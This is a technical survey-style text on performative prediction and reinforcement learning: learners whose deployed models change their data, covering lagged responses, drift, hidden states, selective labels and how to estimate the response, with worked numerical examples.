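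With only one state, a learner can still find a stable mixture, because the expected reward is linear in the policy and the no-regret argument applies. With several states, the value is linear in the occupancy measure, but each deployment changes the set of feasible occupancy measures. Optimizing over policies instead keeps the feasible set fixed, but the value is no longer concave. The existing proof for mixtures needs both a fixed feasible set and a concave value, so it does not extend to decision processes with abrupt responses.

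## What if the environment responds slowly or also drifts by itself?

If the environment responds slowly, a learner has to wait longer to see the effect of its model. But the data also change less between rounds, which can stop retraining from overshooting. If the environment also drifts by itself, the best model keeps changing even if the learner changes nothing.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, introduced the *stateful response*, in which the next distribution of the data depends on the present one as well as on the deployed model:

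dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

The transition map Tr is fixed, but the learner does not know it. In one of their examples, the data move a fraction q of the way towards the full response in each round:

dₜ = (1 − q)·dₜ₋₁ + q·D(θₜ).

When q = 1, the model reduces to the memoryless setting of the earlier sections. In a talk on the paper, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2021) contrasted commuters, who choose again each day between car and train, with high schools, which learn about new college admission criteria at different times. Only the high school example needs a model with memory.

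### Lag can slow retraining or stabilise it

Suppose the average response in the promotion example moves only halfway to 1 + εx in each round. Retraining sets the promotion level x to the last average response, so the next response is ½x + ½(1 + εx). Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable level by (1 + ε)/2 instead of ε. At ε = 0.25, lag slows convergence because the factor rises from 0.25 to 0.625. For the annoyed customers, with ε = −1.2, the factor changes from −1.2 to −0.1, so lag turns the cycle into fast convergence.

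| Round | ε = 0.25, immediate | ε = 0.25, halfway | ε = −1.2, immediate | ε = −1.2, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | 1.203 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 1.328 | 1.252 | 0 | 0.454 |
| Stable level | 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.4545 | 0.4545 |

For a general q, the factor is 1 − q(1 − ε). If customers react against promotion, retraining converges when q is small enough, however strong the reaction. But if ε is above 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every positive q, so lag slows the growth in the distance to the stable level but doesn't stop it. At ε = 1.5 and q = 0.5, the distance still grows by a quarter in each round.

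Memory can also make retraining unstable if the effects of successive deployments add up. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome z follows zₜ = 1 + εzₜ₋₁ + εθₜ, and the model θ predicts z under squared loss. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ. At ε = 0.4, θ converges to 5, but at ε = 0.6 it grows without limit, although raising θ by 1 immediately raises z by only 0.6. If θ stays fixed, z eventually settles at (1 + εθ)/(1 − ε), so at ε = 0.6 the same increase in θ raises z by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 in the long run.

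Their general theorem has the same explanation. Let ε now limit both how strongly the new distribution depends on the model and how strongly it depends on the old distribution. Retraining converges if ε(1 + β/μ) is below 1, which is equivalent to

[ε/(1 − ε)]·β/μ < 1.

This is the usual condition on feedback strength, with long-run sensitivity replacing immediate sensitivity. It is sufficient but not necessary. In the halfway example with ε = 0.25, the old response has a weight of ½, so the joint constant is ½ and the theorem's left-hand side is exactly 1. The condition fails, but retraining still converges because the environment depends much less on the model than on its own past state. A learner that accepts a stable mixture does not need this condition, because Farina and Perdomo's no-regret argument also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployments.

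### Waiting before retraining

An organisation can also keep each model in use until the response has nearly settled before refitting, which Brown and colleagues call delayed retraining. In the promotion example with ε = 0.25 and a halfway response, refitting every third round multiplies the error by 0.344 per retraining. Reducing the error to a thousandth then takes 7 retrainings over 21 rounds, compared with 15 retrainings over 15 rounds when refitting every round.

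In the example with the annoyed customers, waiting removes the lag that made retraining stable. The factor per retraining is −0.65 if the platform waits two rounds, −0.925 if it waits three and −1.06 if it waits four. With a four-round wait, retraining no longer converges.

Brown and colleagues tested both procedures on a simulated loan market with three groups, each starting from the same 18,357 credit records. The first group reacted to the current classifier, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Delayed retraining needed fewer retrainings at the two weaker of three response strengths, but retraining every round took less time in all settings. At the middle strength, the best-informed group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the worst-informed one over the first ten rounds, and delay hardly changed this gap (2.09% against 2.37%). The gap disappeared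 once the classifier was stable.

### Decision processes that change gradually

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends this analysis to policies. The rewards and transition probabilities in each round depend on the deployed policy, with sensitivity ι, and on the previous round's rewards and transition probabilities, with sensitivity κ. A slowly changing environment has a κ close to 1. As in Mandal and colleagues' work, the learner's objective includes a penalty with weight λ, and the proofs hold only if λ is large enough.

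Delayed retraining deploys each policy k times but learns only from the last deployment's data and wastes the rest. *Mixed delayed repeated retraining* uses data from all k deployments. Later deployments are closer to the settled environment, so the method takes v times as many samples from each deployment as from the one before, with v above 1. A larger v reduces the error from outdated data but makes less data available.

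The table applies the bounds of Rank and colleagues to a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, κ = 0.9 and a target accuracy of 0.1. The rows on samples and penalties omit constants.

| | Retraining every round | Delayed | Mixed delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrainings if the learner sees the environment exactly | 115 | 6 | no separate result |
| Retrainings with finite data | 233 | 211 | 211 |
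| Samples per deployment, at equal λ | 10,000 times the delayed figure | 1 | about 0.1 |
| Required λ is proportional to | κ/(1 − κ) with finite data | ι/(1 − κ) | ι/(1 − κ) |

Retraining less often does not necessarily reduce the number of deployments. If ι = 0.1 and the environment moves by at most 1 per round, the exact version of delayed retraining keeps each policy for 44 rounds, for a total of 264 rounds. With finite data, its advantage in the number of retrainings almost vanishes. The savings in data are larger. For long waits, the mixed method needs only (v − 1)/v times as many samples per deployment as delayed retraining. The proof requires v > 1/κ, so this fraction can come close to 1 − κ.

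The penalty determines how far the result is from the policy that is stable for the actual rewards. If a share 1 − κ of a population adapts to the policy each round, the sensitivity ι is proportional to 1 − κ, so the penalty for either delayed method does not depend on how slowly people adapt. But the penalty for retraining every round grows without limit as adaptation slows. This growth may be a weakness of the proof, since lag made retraining more stable in the annoyed-customers example.

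Rank and colleagues compared the methods in a version of Mandal and colleagues' grid simulation. After each deployment, a second agent, which could overrule the first, mixed its old policy with a new response. When the new response was weighted 0.5 or 0.15, the mixed method settled fastest and varied least over 20 runs, although it retrained only every third round. Varying k from 3 to 10 or v from 1.1 to 1.8 made little difference.

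The mixed method also settled fastest at weights of 0.85 and 0.95, where the environment has almost no memory and old data should help little. Rank and colleagues attribute this to its larger samples, which reduce noise. The main runs used v = 1.1, but the proof would require a value above 2 at a weight of 0.5, so the theorem does not explain the result. Rank and colleagues measured the distance to the average of the last ten occupancy measures from the same run, after nearly 12,000 deployments. This shows when a method stops changing, but not whether it has found the stable policy. All three methods ended with similar rewards.

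### Accounting for future responses

Lag is a greater obstacle when the goal is to find the optimal model. In the promotion example with ε = 0.25, suppose the platform raises promotion from the stable level of 4/3 to the optimal level of 2. If demand closes half the remaining gap to its new long-run level each round, average demand rises only from 1.333 to 1.417 in the first round, and the loss rises from −0.889 to −0.833, so the change looks like a mistake. One round later the loss falls to −0.917, and it eventually approaches −1.

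A learner can work out the long-run response without waiting for it. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, use recent deployments to estimate how the next state of the data depends on the model and the present state. In the promotion example, one extra unit of promotion adds 0.125 to the next response, and one extra unit of the present response adds 0.5. The total long-run effect is 0.125·(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.125/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which is ε. If the model has d parameters and d numbers describe the data, the method needs at least 2d past deployments to estimate both effects, or fewer if people react only to a summary of the model, such as a credit score.

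He, Bolognani and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization*, allow the response to be nonlinear. Each person has a state z, such as an opinion, and a fixed trait b, such as an initial opinion. The state follows

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, θₜ, b).

If θ stays fixed, the state settles at h(θ, b). The goal is to minimise the average loss at these settled states. By the chain rule, its gradient is the average of

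∇_θ ℓ(z; θ) + H·∇_z ℓ(z; θ), with z = h(θ, b),

where the matrix H contains the slopes of h in θ. As in the method of Gao and Liu, the second term accounts for the model's effect on the data, here its long-run effect. Since the learner cannot observe the settled states in advance, the algorithm inserts the current states instead and takes a small step. In the promotion example, the second term moves the platform past the stable level to the optimum.

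Using current states causes an error, but the error stays small if the model changes slowly. Let Vₜ bound the average distance between people's current and settled states. He and colleagues assume that two people with the same trait but different states become more alike under any fixed model, by a factor c below 1 per round. This gives

Vₜ ≤ c·Vₜ₋₁ + C‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖

for some constant C. The error in the gradient is at most proportional to Vₜ. With a step size proportional to 1/√T, the average squared gradient over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, the usual rate for non-convex problems with fixed data. Unlike the bound of Li and Wai, this one leaves no lasting error, because the algorithm follows the slope of the true long-run objective. But a small slope still does not guarantee an optimum.

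The learner also has to know H. According to He and colleagues, it can often estimate H without a full model of the dynamics, but they leave the effect of estimation errors to future work. In their simulations, the algorithm used the correct formulas. One simulation had 1,000 voters with opinions in 20 dimensions, who moved towards party positions they liked and away from those they disliked. The algorithm found a position with more eventual support than gradient retraining did, whether retraining took a step every round or every fifth round. In a second simulation, a recommender set prices for 100 items while a user's choices adjusted gradually. Both retraining methods settled on clearly worse prices, and a derivative-free method converged slowly.

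The assumption that differences in people's states fade excludes populations that can settle in several ways under the same model. The voter simulation does not fully satisfy this assumption, because voters on opposite sides of a party's position can move apart. But the party's position and a voter's starting opinion still determined a unique final opinion, so the objective was well defined.

### When the world drifts for other reasons

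In all these models, the data stop changing if the learner keeps its model fixed. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add a part that keeps changing regardless:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)·D(θ) + αₜ·Pₜ.

The outside distribution Pₜ could reflect seasons, new laws or market forces, and αₜ is its share of the data in round t. Each round has its own stable model and optimal model, so Lee and Zrnic define stability regret as the learner's total performative risk minus the total risk of each round's stable model. Optimality regret uses each round's optimal model instead. A learner has low regret only if it tracks these models as they change.

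Outside influence makes retraining easier in one respect, because it dilutes the feedback. If the outside share is always at least α, each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the current stable model by at most (1 − α)ρ, so retraining can work even when ρ is above 1. When (1 − α)ρ is below 1, stability regret is at most a constant times the sum of the initial distance to the stable model and the total distance the stable model moves. Average regret per round then goes to zero if that total distance grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

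Suppose that half the customers in the promotion example respond immediately with ε = 1.5, while the other half ignore promotion and have an average demand of m. Retraining on the first half alone would diverge, but retraining on both halves together closes a quarter of the distance to the stable level, 2 + 2m, each round. If m rises by 0.1 per round, the stable level rises by 0.2, because the responsive customers amplify the drift. The platform ends up 0.8 behind the stable level and stays there while m keeps rising, and regret keeps growing. If m stops rising, the platform catches up.

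Lee and Zrnic tested this on credit records of 30,000 people, with simulated applicants who changed their features to improve their scores. A larger outside component increased the stability regret of retraining when that component jumped at random every round, but reduced the regret when the component stayed fixed.

Following the optimal model is harder. Lee and Zrnic propose a derivative-free method that deploys two slightly different models on two halves of the population. If the performative risk is convex in every round, optimality regret after T rounds is at most of order

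d√T·(1 + total distance travelled by the optimal model),

where d is the number of parameters. The average regret is guaranteed to vanish only if this distance grows more slowly than √T. A version that deploys one model at a time requires it to grow more slowly than T^(1/4). Outside influence again helps with convexity, since the feedback strength that matters is (1 − α)ρ.

### Measuring a slow response in a drifting world

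Lee and Zrnic's guarantees do not separate the learner's effect from outside drift, and their performative component D(θ) has no memory. Memory makes this separation harder. The earlier test was to keep the model fixed and see whether the data keep changing. But after the platform raises promotion from 4/3 to 2, a halfway response keeps rising by 0.083, 0.042, 0.021 and so on while promotion stays at 2. For a few rounds, a platform with noisy data could easily mistake this for outside growth in demand. Comparing two halves of the population cancels drift that affects both equally, but an early comparison still misses the part of the response that has not happened yet.

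Waiting longer reduces the error from a slow response but increases the error from drift. In the same example, the part of the response still missing after k rounds is 0.167/2ᵏ. If outside demand falls by 0.01 per round, drift adds an error of 0.01k to a before-and-after comparison. The total error is smallest after three or four rounds, but the platform can calculate this only if it already knows the speed of the response and the rate of drift.

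Even without lag, a learner must choose when to deploy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) examines a learner that decides after every data point whether to deploy its updated model or collect more data first. With lag, the proofs of Brown and colleagues and of Rank and colleagues use waiting times that depend on sensitivities an organisation would not normally know. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is.

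The best model also depends on how much the future counts. Brown and colleagues, Izzo and colleagues and He and colleagues all judge a model by its loss once the environment has settled, which ignores losses along the way. If the platform with a halfway response discounts each future round by a factor γ, the best level to settle at is

x = 1/(1 − ε − ε/(2 − γ)).

At ε = 0.25 this is 1.71 for γ = 0.5 and 1.91 for γ = 0.9, and it approaches 2 only as γ approaches 1.

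A learner could also do better by changing its model over time than by keeping the best fixed one. Kehrenberg and colleagues treat the stateful problem as a decision process whose state is the current data distribution. Planning then means choosing a sequence of models, and Brown and colleagues leave open whether cycling between a few states might be good enough. The methods in this section do not optimise over such sequences. They also assume that the effects of past deployments fade, an assumption that fails if exploration can do irreversible damage or if the state that governs the response is hidden.

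## What can be learned when the state of the environment is hidden?

Operators of deployed systems rarely see the whole environment. A platform surveys only some of its customers, and a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Neither can directly observe what people believe about its policy or how far they have adapted to it. This hidden state matters most when the learner wants the best policy, because finding that policy usually takes experiments, and an experiment can permanently change the population.

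### Partially observed decision processes

The standard model of hidden state is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. After action a, the learner receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a), rather than seeing the next state s′ as it would in an ordinary decision process. It has to choose its next action from the history of its actions and observations.

A learner that knows O and the transition probabilities P can condense this history into a belief b(s), the probability that the current state is s. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) gives the usual update by Bayes' rule:

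b′(s′) = (1/c)·O(o | s′, a)·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·b(s),

where the sum runs over all states s and c makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a platform's customers are either trusting or wary, with equal probability. A week brings a complaint with probability 10% if they are trusting and 30% if they are wary. After a complaint, the probability that they are wary is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 75%.

Many policy-dependent environments are fixed environments of this kind with part of the state left out. In the self-driving car example, other drivers cut in once they know that the car always drives carefully, so the traffic seems to depend on the car's policy. This dependence disappears if the state includes the other drivers' estimate of how often the car drives carefully. The car's actions change this estimate and the estimate changes the traffic, both by fixed rules, but the car cannot observe the estimate.

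Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, carry out this rewriting for a leader, such as a sales platform, whose followers adapt to its policy with a learning algorithm. Each episode has two phases:

1. The followers' algorithm repeatedly asks what the leader would do in some situation, and updates the followers' policies after each answer. The leader earns nothing.
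2. The leader plays against the policies that the followers have learned, and collects its reward.

The hidden state includes everything the followers' algorithm has stored. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that every leader policy earns the same expected reward in this fixed process as in the original problem, provided that the policy acts the same way in the same situation both while the followers learn and afterwards. Without this condition, the leader could be generous during learning and then exploit the followers.

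The rewriting alone does not make learning feasible. It needs a simulator that restarts the followers in every episode, and a real population cannot be restarted. The proof also shows that the two problems have the same solution, but not that an algorithm will find it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues show that a learner that updates only on the second phase can move in the wrong direction even on average, because its updates leave out the effect of its earlier answers on the followers. In their training runs, part of the learning algorithm had access to hidden information from the simulator. With this access, the method learned rules for displaying sellers that raised simulated consumers' average surplus by 8.4% over the best fixed price cap.

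Without a simulator, the learner has to infer P and O from observations that may contain little information about the state. If the probability of a complaint is 50% in one state and 51% in another, telling the states apart takes on the order of 10,000 observations, and the state may change before the learner has collected them. According to *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023), existing guarantees rely on extra structure, such as observations that reveal enough about the state, and can weaken when hidden states produce similar observations.

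### Outcomes only for the people selected

A learner that chooses whose outcomes it sees can be misled even if the population never responds to its policy. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine-tenths of applicants have a feature x = −1 and the rest have x = 1. The bank predicts repayment with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ lies between 0 and a limit B, and it lends if θx is at least 0.

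If the bank could see every applicant's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, because a higher θ lowers the prediction for nine-tenths of the applicants. But if the bank deploys any positive θ, it lends only to people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises θ to B, as far from the best choice as possible. The bank then keeps rejecting the other applicants and never learns that they would have repaid. The example is extreme because a single weight cannot give both groups a high prediction.

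The remedy of Valdrighi and colleagues is to assume the worst about missing outcomes, within limits. Suppose the bank knows that a rejected applicant would repay with a probability between l and u. Robust retraining minimises the actual loss on accepted applicants plus an upper bound on the expected loss for rejected ones. For a logistic model whose feature vectors have length at most R, one round differs from retraining with all outcomes by at most

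(R/μ) × (share of applicants rejected) × (average of u − l among them).

If the feedback strength ρ is below 1, the long-run distance to the stable model is at most the largest such gap divided by 1 − ρ. With R/μ = 10, ρ = 0.5 and 40% of applicants rejected, this bound is 8 if the bank knows nothing about the rejected applicants and 0.8 if the intervals have an average width of 0.1. Under robust retraining, the model might keep moving within that distance, since no proof shows that it converges.

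The bank can narrow the intervals if it knows that the probability of repayment changes by at most L per unit of distance between applicants' features. With L = 0.15, an applicant half a unit away from accepted applicants who repay 60% of the time has a repayment probability between 52.5% and 67.5%. This assumes that the deployed model does not change how likely people with given features are to repay. If it does, the intervals must be wider.

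In a simulated loan market with 100,000 applicants per round, the average interval width fell to about 0.08 over 400 rounds, and robust retraining ended 0.212 from the stable model. Retraining on accepted applicants alone ended farther away, and reusing data from earlier deployments hardly helped. When the bank overestimated L by half, the distance rose to 0.282. Underestimating L by half reduced the distance to 0.159, but the true probabilities may then lie outside the intervals, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. The bank cannot estimate L from records of accepted applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues also tested an estimate from a small group accepted at random, which costs the bank money whenever one of them defaults.

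### A population summarised by a few statistics

Chen and Hanasusanto (2026), in *Online Performative Decision Making with Latent Distribution States*, study a learner that controls a single evolving population and sees only samples of it. They assume that m averages contain everything relevant to its decisions. For a health agency, these could include the share of people who are ill and the share who take their medicine. If ψ(Z) lists the relevant facts about a person Z, the state is s = E[ψ(Z)], and

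average reward = w·Ψ(s, a), next state = M·Φ(s, a).

The learner knows the functions ψ, Ψ and Φ, but not the p numbers in w or the m × q matrix M. The functions may be nonlinear, so the model is linear only in w and M. In each round the learner estimates s from a sample of n people, chooses an action and measures the reward on a second sample. The population then moves to its next state.

Chen and Hanasusanto measure regret over H rounds against a planner that knows w and M, sees s exactly and chooses the best sequence of actions. This is a harder benchmark than the best fixed model.

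Their central condition is *recoverability*. There must be constants K and α, with α below 1, such that for any two states s and s′ and any action a, some action a′ satisfies

|r(s, a) − r(s′, a′)| ≤ K‖s − s′‖ and ‖T(s, a) − T(s′, a′)‖ ≤ α‖s − s′‖,

where r is the average reward and T the next state. In plain words, a learner in the wrong state can imitate what it would have done in the right one, at a limited cost, and end up closer to where it would have been. If it keeps doing this, the total cost is at most

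K‖s − s′‖·(1 + α + α² + …) = K‖s − s′‖/(1 − α).

The total loss from a mistake is therefore bounded, however long the horizon is. In the promotion example with a halfway response, using the same promotion level from two different demand levels halves the gap in demand each round, so α = ½. If the promotion level is at most 10, profits differ by at most 10 times the gap, so K = 10. An experiment that lowers average demand by 0.1 then reduces later profit by at most 10 × 0.1/(1 − ½) = 2. ε does not appear in this calculation because recoverability here limits how long the past matters, not how strongly customers respond.

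The algorithm plans optimistically. It estimates w and M by regression, keeps all values that fit the data, and acts as if the most favourable ones were true. If the result is worse than predicted, the new data rule out some of those values. However, an optimistic planner may aim for a favourable state that the true environment never reaches. One version of the algorithm avoids this by assuming that every plausible model is recoverable.

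A second version of the algorithm assumes only that the true environment is recoverable. It lists the plausible combinations of action, reward and next state, and deletes any that at least one other state cannot match within the limits above. A deletion can leave another combination without a match, so the algorithm repeats the check until there is nothing left to delete. The true combinations match one another, so they are not deleted and the planner remains optimistic.

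The regret bound has five parts. In the table, C is K/(1 − α) and Δ is the spacing of the algorithm's planning grid.

| Source of regret | Size over H rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Learning the rewards | √(pH) + p√(H/n) |
| Learning the transitions | C√(mqH) |
| Changing plans as estimates improve | C(p + q) |
| Estimating the state from samples | H(p + Cq + 1)√(m/n) |
| Planning on a grid | HΔ |

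The last two parts grow in proportion to H unless the samples become larger and the grid finer. The sample size must be large compared with (m + log H)·log H, which for three statistics (m = 3) is about 68 at H = 1,000 and 232 at H = 1 million. It is unclear whether a fixed sample size causes a lasting loss. Chen and Hanasusanto proved a loss of at least order H/√n when each round has an unrelated population, but in an evolving population, earlier samples also help locate the present state.

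### Pricing experiments

Chen and Hanasusanto tested the value of planning ahead by simulating supermarket pricing with a demand model fitted to sales records from the retailer Dominick's. The state is the reference price, which is the price customers have come to expect. A discount raises sales now but lowers the reference price, which makes the normal price look expensive later. The table shows average profit over 100 weeks for 39 products, with 20 simulated runs each.

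| Pricing policy | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Maximises estimated current profit | 3,286 |
| Maximises an optimistic estimate of current profit | 3,355 |
| Plans ahead with best estimates | 3,641 |
| Plans ahead optimistically | 3,703 |
| Plans ahead with the true parameters | 3,969 |

Planning ahead raised profit by 10.8% without optimism, with gains on 36 of the 39 products, and by 10.4% with optimism. Adding optimism to planning with best estimates raised profit by only 1.7%. These gains are not representative of supermarkets in general, because Chen and Hanasusanto kept only 39 of an initial 369 products after checks on data and model fit, and for each one they picked a store where reference prices mattered for the choice of policy.

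The learner also saw the reference price directly, so the experiment does not test learning from a hidden state. The experiment also does not include the version that deletes unmatched combinations. In a separate simulation, that version had lower regret than both optimistic planning without deletions and planning with best estimates, but the learner saw the state in that simulation too.

### When one action fixes the future

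Without a condition such as recoverability, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than H. To prove this, Chen and Hanasusanto use two environments that differ only in a sign σ, +1 in one and −1 in the other. The state u starts at 0, actions range from −1 to 1, and each round's reward is (1 + u)/2.

1. Before the first action, the two environments look identical, so the learner must choose a without any evidence about σ.
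2. This action sets u = σa for ever. Later actions have no effect.
3. A planner that knows σ chooses a = σ. This makes u equal to 1, and the planner earns 1 in every later round.
4. The learner earns (1 + σa)/2 in each later round, which is (1 − σa)/2 less.
5. Averaged over the two signs, this loss is ½ whatever a is. In at least one environment, the expected regret is therefore at least (H − 1)/2.

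That is a regret of at least 50 over 101 rounds. If a is not zero, the learner can work out σ as soon as it sees the new state, but by then it is too late to use it. Choosing a = 0 gives up half the attainable reward in both environments. Randomising does not help because only the average action matters, and larger samples would not help because the example contains no noise. Recoverability fails because two different values of u never move closer together. The proof shows that some condition has to exclude such traps, but not that recoverability in this exact form is necessary.

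The same example shows that stability is a much weaker goal. If the learner chooses a = 1 when σ = −1, it earns nothing from the second round onwards, yet its regret on the data that arose is zero, because no other fixed action would have earned more on those data. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee for stable mixtures holds even if the learner cannot observe the state behind the data. The learner must still see the outcomes, so selective labels remain a problem.

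### Exploring a population that cannot be reset

After a bad experiment, a city cannot restore its drivers' old habits the way a simulator can be reset. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes the theory of irreversible costs as limited. The earlier guarantees it reviews for learners without outside help assume a policy known to be safe, periodic resets and observable safety costs.

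Its alternative is to let the learner ask a mentor for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this idea for decision processes, with a learner that acts alone in familiar states and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The aim is to make the total chance of catastrophe approach zero, since even a 1% risk per round leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 100 rounds. In the two-sign example, one question to a mentor who knows σ would remove all regret. But a new policy may have no such mentor, because nobody has yet seen how the population will respond to it.

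A learner can also do nothing when the risk is unclear. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the learner can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. Always acting in the first round can lead to infinite expected regret. But if every case is far from all familiar ones, no algorithm, however cautious, can keep regret from growing in proportion to time. Abstaining also helps only if inaction is safe, and in the two-sign example, choosing a = 0 fixes the future just as any other action does.

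An organisation may be able to experiment on a small, separate group first. If each customer had their own u but shared the same σ, one customer's reaction would reveal the sign for everyone else. This approach fails if the response depends on scale, as it does in traffic, where a few drivers on a side road do not cause the congestion that thousands would.

### Partial observation in performative reinforcement learning

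Performative reinforcement learning has almost no theory of hidden states. Mandal and Radanović, Rank et al., Pollatos et al., and Chen and Huang all define policies that choose an action based on the current state, which the learner sees.

There appears to be no guarantee for a learner that must infer a hidden state from indirect signals while its own policy changes how that state behaves. The closest results cover parts of this problem. Gerstgrasser and colleagues allow private information and partial observations but need a simulated response. Chen and Hanasusanto learn from a real trajectory, but their hidden state consists of averages that the learner can estimate directly from samples.

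Such a learner would face a difficulty that ordinary POMDPs do not have, because a new policy can change what an observation means. In the complaint example, suppose a new policy annoys trusting customers so much that they too complain with probability 30%. A complaint is then no evidence of whether customers are wary, but a learner that still uses the old probabilities will wrongly raise its estimate that they are wary from 50% to 75% when it sees one.

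### Statistics, tests and planning costs

Chen and Hanasusanto assume that the learner knows which statistics describe the population, but a wrong choice can hide important differences. Suppose that in the promotion example, half the customers adapt at once and the other half close only a tenth of the gap per round. With promotion held at 2, demand in both groups eventually settles at 1.5. If both groups are already at 1.5, average demand stays there. If the fast group is at 2 and the slow group at 1, the average is also 1.5, but it falls to 1.275 in the next round. A platform that tracks only the overall average cannot distinguish these cases, so it needs both group averages. No method yet finds a sufficient set of statistics with a regret guarantee in this setting.

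It is also unclear how to test recoverability before taking a risk. The algorithm that deletes unmatched combinations takes K and α as inputs. A platform can make a small change and check whether demand returns, but the result is weak evidence about a change ten times as large. In the two-sign example no test is possible, because every first action is irreversible. The platform would have to rely on prior knowledge, such as evidence that customers in similar markets forget old prices within a few months.

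Finally, planning can require a lot of computation even with good estimates. With N grid states and J combinations of action, reward and next state at each, a simple version of the deletion step makes up to about N²J² comparisons per pass. For one statistic with 100 grid points and 2,000 combinations per point, that is 40 billion comparisons. Three statistics at the same resolution give a million grid states and 4 × 10¹⁸ comparisons, even if J stays the same. Chen and Hanasusanto note that better search methods can reduce the computation, especially with few statistics, and that the algorithm replans only occasionally. Their bounds measure regret, not computing time, so they don't show whether the method is practical for a population that needs many statistics.

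## How can the response to a policy be estimated?

To estimate how its environment responds to a policy, a learner must either vary the policies it deploys or make assumptions in place of that variation. Methods differ in how strong their assumptions are, how many deployments they need, and how far their estimates hold beyond the policies already tried.

### Why one deployment is not enough

Suppose the platform in the promotion example has settled at the stable level of 4/3 and observes an average response of 4/3. Three different explanations fit this observation exactly.

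| Average response to promotion level x | Effect of promotion | Optimal level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.25x | Builds demand | 2 |
| 4/3 | None | 4/3 |
| 2 − 0.5x | Puts customers off | 1 |

More customers at the same level would make the measurement more precise, but they would not favour any of the three explanations.

A model that makes a separate prediction for each person may seem to avoid this problem, because its predictions already differ between people. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, showed that this is not enough in general. They consider predictions that affect only the outcome, such as a predicted default risk that determines a borrower's interest rate. The aim is to learn

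M(x, ŷ) = the average outcome of people with features x if they receive the prediction ŷ.

A learner that knows M can evaluate a new model f before deploying it by substituting f(x) for ŷ. But if the deployed model is a fixed function of the features, everyone with the same x receives the same prediction. Suppose the average outcome is bx + αŷ and the model predicts ŷ = cx. The average outcome in the data is then (b + αc)x, so the learner can estimate b + αc but cannot separate the direct effect b from the effect α of the prediction.

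Leaving the prediction out of the analysis also causes error. If a learner fits outcomes to features under one model and then deploys another, its mean squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. With α = 0.5 and a root mean square difference of 0.2, the increase is 0.01. But adding the prediction as an input can cause a larger error. In a simulation based on US census records, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues fitted 200,000 records collected under one deterministic linear model. In the fit, the prediction accounted for the entire outcome, and the error under a new model was larger than that of a fit without the prediction.

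Kehrenberg and colleagues classify performative problems by how much the learner knows about the distribution map. At one extreme, the learner knows enough to simulate the response and needs no experiments. The methods below are for learners that know less.

| Approach | What it assumes | Variation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random or abrupt differences in predictions | Each prediction affects only the person it concerns | Differences between similar people under one model |
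| Behavioural model | What people want and what changing costs them | Sometimes only data from before and after one deployment |
| Parametric distribution map | The general form of the response | Models spread over the permitted range |
| Differences between deployments | A smooth response that does not drift | Several deployments, usually close together |

### Variation within one deployment

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which an operator can determine M using data from a single model, provided the operator recorded each prediction along with the features and the outcome.

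The most direct method is to add random noise to the predictions. People with the same features then receive different predictions, and comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the prediction. The estimate holds for any new model whose predictions could also have occurred under the old one. In the linear example, suppose outcomes vary around their average with standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation τ. The standard error of the estimate of α is then about 1/(τ√n) for n people. With τ = 0.1, reducing this error to 0.1 takes 10,000 people. Halving τ changes each person's prediction less, but requires four times as many people for the same precision.

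A complicated model can serve the same purpose without noise if the direct effect of the features is simple. Suppose the direct effect is bx and the model predicts ŷ = x² + x. The average outcome is then (b + α)x + αx², so the coefficient of x² equals α. This works only if the direct effect is linear. If it also contains a term 0.3x², the estimate of α is too high by 0.3, and the error cannot be detected from the data.

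Finally, a classifier with a cutoff treats people just above and just below it differently, although they are otherwise almost alike. A jump in outcomes at the cutoff therefore measures the effect of the decision. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It estimates the effect near the cutoff, but extending the estimate to everyone else requires assuming that features and predictions have additive effects on the outcome.

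All three approaches fail if one person's prediction affects other people's outcomes, as in traffic. The operator then has to randomise over whole cities or periods, as Google did when it alternated its routing algorithms by day. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also leave open how to identify the response when people change their features as well as their outcomes.

### Fitting a model of the response

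An assumption about people's motives can reduce the number of models a lender must deploy to estimate their response. In one standard model of strategic behaviour, people with original features x₀ choose new features x to maximise their score θ·x minus a penalty for changing, ‖x − x₀‖²/(2b). Their best choice is x = x₀ + bθ. The only unknown is b, which measures how readily people change, so the lender can estimate it by comparing average features before and after deploying a single model.

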